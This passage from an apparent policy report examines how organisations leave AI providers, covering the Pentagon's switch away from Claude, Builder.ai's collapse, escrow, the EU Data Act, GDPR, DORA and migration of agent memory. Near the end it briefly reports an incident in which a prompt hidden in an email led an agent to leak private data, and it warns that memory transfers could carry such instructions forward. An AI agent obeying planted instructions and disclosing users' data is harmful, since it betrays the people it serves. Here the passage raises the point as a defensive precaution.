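Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" Claude's removal because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle, and contractors wondered whether to keep a quick way to return to Claude. They had some reason to, since by late August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. Six months is therefore a poor measure of the removal's technical difficulty.

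Sankar's claim is hard to accept in full, because the return to Excel was a loss for the people concerned, at least in March. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, notes that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor whose own platform had included Claude. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This is weaker evidence against Sankar's claim than it appears, because the official blamed GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, for offering no way to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, which would be a problem with any model.

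Michael may also be right that users prefer the new models. AI improves so quickly that a model installed in the summer could easily be better than the one it replaced. Leaving Anthropic would still have required the work of installing it.

### From one AI to another

Other AI models took over most of the work. Sankar says the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with some whose weights anyone can download. The case is therefore decent evidence that a large organisation can change its AI provider in about half a year, but weak evidence that people could take the work back from AI.

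Two of the five needs were fairly easy to meet. Staff could still find the current situation in the underlying systems, and Claude probably left few unfinished commitments, because it mostly answered questions. If it stopped halfway through a summary, another model could start again from the same documents. The hospital's purchasing agent is harder to replace because it has made promises to suppliers.

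Working know-how was harder to transfer because much of it was in prompts tuned to Claude and in users' habits. People already had their logins and authority, but getting access for the new models was slow. An analyst who relied on one of Claude's summaries in February might have to explain the reasons for that judgement in November. The analyst could find the summary and the prompt behind it only if the department or its contractors had kept them, and what they kept is not public. The number of workflows they rebuilt and the mistakes the new models made in their first weeks are also unknown.

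Returning the work to people would have been a much larger undertaking. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to four. He has an interest in making the saving sound large, but even if the true reduction were a tenth as large, the Pentagon would need 100 times as many hours from trained planners to keep the same pace. Even if people understood every record perfectly, there might be too few of them to do all the work, and someone would have to decide what to drop.

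The Pentagon is now less dependent on any one model. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely only on Claude, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected the ban to affect it very little because it didn't depend on a single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The supply officer could get some of the same protection by keeping a few dozen old reports with correct lists of trucks and running them through a second model every few months.

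But the department may be becoming more dependent on Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an AI chief as saying that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. If the data and workflows stay in Maven, the department can change the underlying model more easily but will find it harder to leave Palantir.

The Pentagon also had favourable conditions for a forced change. It had six months, several rival models, and a provider that had repeatedly offered to help remove its product. A customer whose provider goes bankrupt may have no such help and would have to rely on what its contract and the law allow it to recover.

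## Escrow, open formats and data portability when a provider fails

Builder.ai was a British company that built apps and websites for businesses with the help of AI. On 20 May 2025 it announced that it was insolvent. It had raised $250 million two years earlier, and it reportedly owed Amazon and Microsoft more than $100 million when it collapsed, according to The Stack (2025).

Builder.ai's customers described the app they wanted to Natasha, its AI assistant, which promised a price and a schedule up front. Human developers then built the app, partly from reusable building blocks, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* explains. To keep such an app running, a shop that took orders through it would have needed the code, the shop's own data, servers, and documentation that another developer could follow. Even retrieving the code might have been complicated,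 because the shop may not have had the right to take the shared building blocks.

The servers were at risk too. In a statement published by Silicon Canals, Builder.ai's side said the company had negotiated a 50% discount on the $88 million it owed AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but that its lenders' demands had put it in breach of the payment plan. Any app that ran on servers in Builder.ai's name therefore depended on a bill that its owner didn't control and probably didn't know about.

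It is hard to establish what happened to the customers the statement promised to protect. The National (2025) found a comment on Builder.ai's LinkedIn page asking how customers would get "their code for completed apps they paid for". Codekeeper states that customers' apps went offline and their data disappeared. This may be true of some customers, but Codekeeper sells protection against such losses. Independent reporters seem to have concentrated on the company's finances and staff. BusinessCloud (2025) reported that two months after filing for bankruptcy in the United States, Builder.ai still had no administrators in Britain, so about 200 former employees lacked the case number they needed to claim redundancy money from the government. British customers may have had similar trouble finding anyone with the authority to release their code.

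### How source code escrow works

The traditional protection is source code escrow, in which a software supplier and its customer agree with a neutral company, the escrow agent, that it will store a copy of the program's source code. Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. Customers who install a program on their own computers usually receive only a compiled version, which runs but is very hard to change.

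The supplier deposits the source code and the instructions for building the product from it with an escrow agent, and should make a new deposit with each major release. The contract lists the release conditions, typically the supplier's insolvency or its failure to maintain the product. If one of these conditions is met, the customer notifies the agent, and the supplier has a set time to object. An arbitrator settles any dispute. The agent then hands over the deposit, which the customer may use to maintain its own copy of the product but may not sell.

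Nobody normally opens an escrow deposit until the supplier fails, so a useless one can go unnoticed for years. Escrow agents therefore offer verification. The simplest check confirms that the files open and match the supplier's list, which would catch an empty folder or a forgotten password. A more thorough check compiles the code on a clean machine, and often reveals that the build needs a component that exists only on one developer's laptop. The agent can also install the result and compare it with the live product. In the most demanding test, engineers from outside the supplier rebuild everything from the deposited instructions alone. Only this test would reveal how much necessary knowledge the original developers haven't written down.

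Under US bankruptcy law, a customer can generally keep its licence to a bankrupt supplier's software and enforce a related escrow agreement, but it can't make the supplier continue to maintain the product.

Hosted software runs on the supplier's servers, so a customer needs much more than the code to keep it running elsewhere. If a small company supplied the hospital's AI purchasing agent as an online service, the hospital would need the database, the server settings, the security certificates, accounts with every outside service the agent uses, and someone on call to fix faults at night. Some escrow agents also hold the login to the supplier's cloud account, so they can keep the servers on and pay the bill for a while. This might have helped Builder.ai's customers if it had given them an account separate from the one with the $88 million debt.

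The release procedure also takes time. If the supplier had ten working days to object, the hospital would wait two weeks for the deposit, and a week's supply of gloves would run out first.

### What an AI agent's deposit would contain

A deposit for the purchasing agent would need some items that ordinary software doesn't have. The last column is a guess at how a commercial provider would respond.

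| Item | What the hospital could do with it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or the right to run them | Run the same model on other servers | Refuse to hand over the weights of a leading commercial model |
| Prompts | Read the rules the agent followed, such as its spending limits | Agree for the hospital's own prompts, and perhaps allow release of the provider's prompts only after insolvency |
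| Tool connections | See which systems the agent could read or change, and reconnect them | Agree to describe them, but perhaps not to supply the code |
| Agent memory, with the original text | Find the promises and reasons the agent recorded | Agree for ordinary text, but resist for encrypted or inferred material |
| The embedding model | Search the stored embeddings | Refuse if it is proprietary, but state its name and version |
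| Credentials | Log in to suppliers' websites | Refuse, with good reason |

The company that sells the agent often can't deposit the model's weights in escrow because it rents the model from a larger company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the seller fails, though, the larger company will probably still be in business, and the hospital can ask it for a direct contract to use the same model. If the agent runs on a model with downloadable weights, the hospital can keep a copy, but it would need suitable computers to run it.

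A provider also has good reason to refuse to deposit credentials, because a store of customers' passwords would attract attackers. The hospital should instead own its supplier accounts and give the agent logins that the hospital can cancel and replace.

Encrypted compaction items are a harder case, because the hospital may already have them but be unable to read them. It would need the key or a readable copy, and OpenAI is unlikely to put the key in escrow for a customer.

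The larger problem with escrow for an agent is that deposits go out of date. Code from two months ago is usually good enough to start from, but agent memory changes with every order. If the hospital's orders typically take three weeks to complete, a two-month-old deposit would cover almost none of the 212 open now, and nearly all the promises in it would be on orders that had already arrived. Escrow therefore suits the prompts, the tool connections and any code, but the memory needs to be exported at least once a day to somewhere the hospital controls.

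### Switching under the EU Data Act

A customer without an escrow agreement has to rely on whatever the law requires. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of "data processing services" a right to move to another provider or to their own computers. These are mainly cloud computing services, including online software. An AI agent sold that way appears to qualify, but Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the definition as contested, especially for companies that resell services and for many kinds of online software.

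If the hospital were in the EU and its provider were covered, the contract would have to allow this timetable. If the hospital gives notice on 1 March, the notice period must end by 1 May. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must help and keep the service running. The hospital has until at least 30 June, another 30 days, to retrieve anything it missed. The provider can take up to seven months over the move if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the hospital can extend the time for the move once for its own reasons.

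The hospital can take its "exportable data", which the Act defines as "the input and output data, including metadata" that its use of the service generates. It can also take digital assets it has a right to use independently of the contract, such as its own applications and settings. The provider must export the data on request in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", unless the EU has adopted a common standard for that type of service.

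The agent's chats with suppliers should count as input and output, so the nine promises would probably be somewhere in the export. The Act doesn't require anyone to identify them as promises, or to record any the agent made outside those chats. Nor does it require anyone to identify or record the agent's reasons. If the agent wrote down why it blocked a supplier, the note is arguably exportable, but the Act excludes the provider's trade secrets, and a provider might well argue that reasoning traces reveal how its model works. The provider can't use the exclusion to impede or delay the switch. A customer could reply that withholding the agent's memory does that, but its gloves might run out before the dispute is settled.

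One rule requires the contract to list every category of data the customer can take and every category of internal data the provider will hold back as a trade secret. A hospital can therefore find out before signing whether the provider will hold back "agent memory".

The Act requires much more of companies that rent out basic infrastructure, such as servers. They must take reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service gives comparable results from the same input. Providers of online software must supply open interfaces and the data, but not a working replacement. They probably could not do more for an AI agent, since two models may respond quite differently to the same order history.

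The switching rules don't mention insolvency. They are written for a provider with staff to answer the request and money to keep the service running for months, and Builder.ai couldn't meet its payroll that week. A customer could still demand its data from whoever was running the insolvency, but that right is much less useful if the servers are already off.

From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data out. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that internal migration costs will remain. For the hospital, those include the 35 hours its buyer might spend searching for promises, which probably matter more than the fee for transferring a few gigabytes of text.

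The EU may soon loosen these rules for older contracts through a package called the Digital Omnibus. In the version that Greenberg Traurig describes, most of the switching duties would not apply to contracts signed by 12 September 2025 if the provider had adapted most of the service to the customer, or was a small or medium-sized company or one slightly larger. The exemptions would not cover companies that rent out infrastructure, and the ban on switching charges would still apply. A draft opinion for a committee of the European Parliament (2026) warns that broad exemptions could weaken customers' rights to move their data.

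None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the Parliament were still to come. The exemption for smaller providers seems badly aimed from a customer's point of view, because a small company that sells one AI agent is more likely to fail than Amazon.

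### What an individual can take

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives individuals a separate portability right, which lets them obtain personal data they "provided" to one organisation and pass it to another. But the right applies only to automated processing based on the person's consent or a contract with them, as a guide by the company Legiscope explains. It doesn't cover processing done in the public interest or under a legal obligation, so Ms Novak, the claimant whose benefits office told her that a landlord's letter would do, probably couldn't use it.

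A bank's customer could use the right to data portability, but would get only part of what a successor needs. The right covers details the customer typed in and, usually, records of their activity, such as payments. It excludes anything the bank inferred, such as a credit score. An AI agent's conclusion that the customer had a good excuse for a late payment would presumably also count as an inference and be excluded.

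The GDPR's right of access is more useful to both people. It lets them ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, which should include a chat in which the system promised something. It doesn't help the office find such promises in the files of people who don't request a copy.

### Exit plans for banks and insurers

Financial firms have stricter duties, because regulators worry that the failure of a bank's computer supplier could harm others. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires these firms to have exit plans for any computing service that supports a critical or important function. The plans must be "comprehensive, documented" and "sufficiently tested", and must enable the firm to transfer the service and its data to another provider or "reincorporate them in-house".

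Unlike the Data Act's switching rules, DORA explicitly deals with insolvency. Contracts must provide for "access, recovery and return in an easily accessible format" of the firm's data if the provider becomes insolvent or closes. For critical functions, the firm must also consider in advance how the provider's local bankruptcy law might affect urgent recovery of its data, and the contract must include a transition period in which the provider keeps providing the service. The clause can't ensure that an insolvent provider has the money to do so, but the firm will at least have had to consider the risk of insolvency.

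The duty to return data covers only data, but another part of DORA goes further. A firm must be able to leave a provider without "detriment to the continuity and quality of services provided to clients". Suppose a bank's AI agent tells a borrower in chat that he can skip October's repayment, and the bank then has to replace the agent in September. If its staff don't know about the promise and charge him a late fee, the service to that client has suffered. DORA doesn't require a list of promises, but it would be hard for the bank to satisfy the duty without one. DORA covers the reasons behind decisions less directly. A firm's exit also must not limit its compliance with other rules, and some of those require lenders to explain their decisions.

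Britain's equivalent is *SS2/21*, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. It distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed exit", such as one that follows a supplier's insolvency. The PRA expects firms to plan for both and to test the plans as far as possible, but it doesn't prescribe how a firm should leave a supplier, as long as important services continue. Escrow is one of the temporary measures it says firms should consider, "even if these are not suitable long-term solutions". Escode, an escrow company, recommends pairing escrow with verification so that a firm can rebuild the service.

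The statement also asks firms to identify the data they would need to recover first. For the bank, that should be the list of its agent's promises to borrowers, since records of last year's completed repayments can wait.

In 2019 the PRA reviewed how insurers would cope if the companies administering their policies failed. The good practice it found included contract terms for taking over those companies' employees, and an estimate of how many more staff an insurer would need to bring the work back in-house. Employees who move to the insurer bring their know-how and their memory of half-finished cases. There is no good equivalent for an AI agent. The closest is to keep running the same model with the same memory, which is what the provider is least likely to allow. An insurer using an AI agent would have to write down more in advance and keep enough staff who know the work.

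### Moving memory to another model

A customer may prefer to move the agent's memory to a different AI. Anthropic offers individual users a way to do this with Claude. The user pastes a prepared prompt into their old chatbot, asking it to list what it remembers about them, and copies the answer into Claude. The list is in plain language, so the user can correct it before copying it. But it contains only what the old chatbot reports, and the method requires that chatbot to be running, so it would not work if a sudden insolvency had shut the chatbot down.

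A more ambitious idea is to keep the memory outside any one provider's product and connect models to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools such as calendars, email and file stores. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* compares MCP to a USB-C plug and argues that an agent using it could, in principle, change model providers without losing what it has accumulated. The hospital could keep the purchasing agent's notes in its own database and let whichever model it was using read and write them there. The scholar who uses MOSS already does something similar.

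MCP standardizes the connection, but not what a memory should contain. A new model could open the hospital's notes and still be unable to determine whether "hold" means a price that a supplier has agreed to keep or a payment that the hospital is withholding. New America also doubts that companies will cooperate without pressure. The more information an agent has about a customer, the harder it is for the customer to leave, and some companies already restrict access to their data while giving their own agents better connections.

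Memory stored as text files survives a move almost intact, but embeddings don't transfer at all, because each embedding model has its own way of turning text into numbers. In the toy example from earlier, "do not pay supplier A before the credit note" was (0.59, 0.41, 0.69), and a note about gloves was (0.20, 0.90, 0.38). A new embedding model might turn the same sentence about supplier A into (0.12, 0.93, 0.34). The cosine similarity of this new embedding would be 0.69 with the old embedding of the same sentence and above 0.99 with the old embedding of the gloves note, so an agent that asked about supplier A would get the note about gloves.

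Mixing embeddings from two models is often easy to notice because the lists of numbers have different lengths. But OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and its predecessor, text-embedding-ada-002, produce lists of the same length, so a database could mix the two without any error message. The solution is to keep the original text and embed it again. If the agent had 40,000 notes of 50 tokens each, this would cost only 20 cents, even at ten cents per million tokens. If the provider returns only the embeddings, the hospital has to try to reconstruct the text from them, using the same unreliable methods as someone who had stolen them.

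Summaries transfer as text but can lose some of their meaning. The old model wrote them for its own use and may have left out anything it could fill in. "Supplier A, usual terms" might be enough for a model that has those terms in another note, but useless to one that received only the summaries. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The six models in HSC-Bench had quite different pass rates with identical digests. Some were more capable than others, but a customer who changes models can't assume that the new one will use the notes in the same way.

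Customers should not always want a perfect transfer of an agent's memory. New America describes an incident in which a prompt hidden in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations. If an agent had saved a malicious instruction like that to memory, a perfect transfer would copy it to the replacement agent. Someone should read at least the instructions in the memory before the new agent follows them.

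### Open formats that people still can't read

That would be difficult with many exports, and it is the main objection to relying on portability. Both the Data Act and the GDPR ask for a machine-readable format. An export can satisfy them, load perfectly into a competitor's product, and mean nothing to the buyer who has to order gloves tomorrow. Here is what one promise might look like:

`{"ent":"S-0417","st":4,"ref":88213,"exp":1773964800}`

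This is JSON, an open format that nearly any modern program can process. "S-0417" is supplier A, and status 4 means that it has agreed to hold a price if the hospital places a second order. The terms are in chat message 88213. The last number is the deadline, 20 March 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. A buyer could understand the promise immediately if it were written as a sentence, but not in this form.

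The objection is right about the law. DORA's "easily accessible format" comes closest to requiring something a person could use, but even that might mean only a file that opens without special software. New America similarly argues that portability becomes "symbolic" without transparency, because consumers can move their data but can't see what a company has collected.

An open format is still well worth having. Nobody can read an encrypted string without the key, but a programmer who knows what the fields mean could turn the line above, and thousands like it, into sentences in an afternoon. A second AI could do it faster, and the buyer could check a few of its sentences against the chats. A clear list of promises on the provider's website is more pleasant to use, but if the buyer can't export it, it becomes unavailable when the website goes down. Sentences alone are also awkward in large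 numbers, because the buyer will want to sort 212 orders by deadline, which is what the fields are for. The hospital should ask for both, with a plain sentence stored in each record next to the codes.

The hospital also needs its own copy of the key to the codes. The Data Act requires providers to explain their data structures and formats in an online register, where the hospital could look up status 4. The provider hosts that register, so it may disappear on the same day as the service, and the hospital should save a copy of it with every export.
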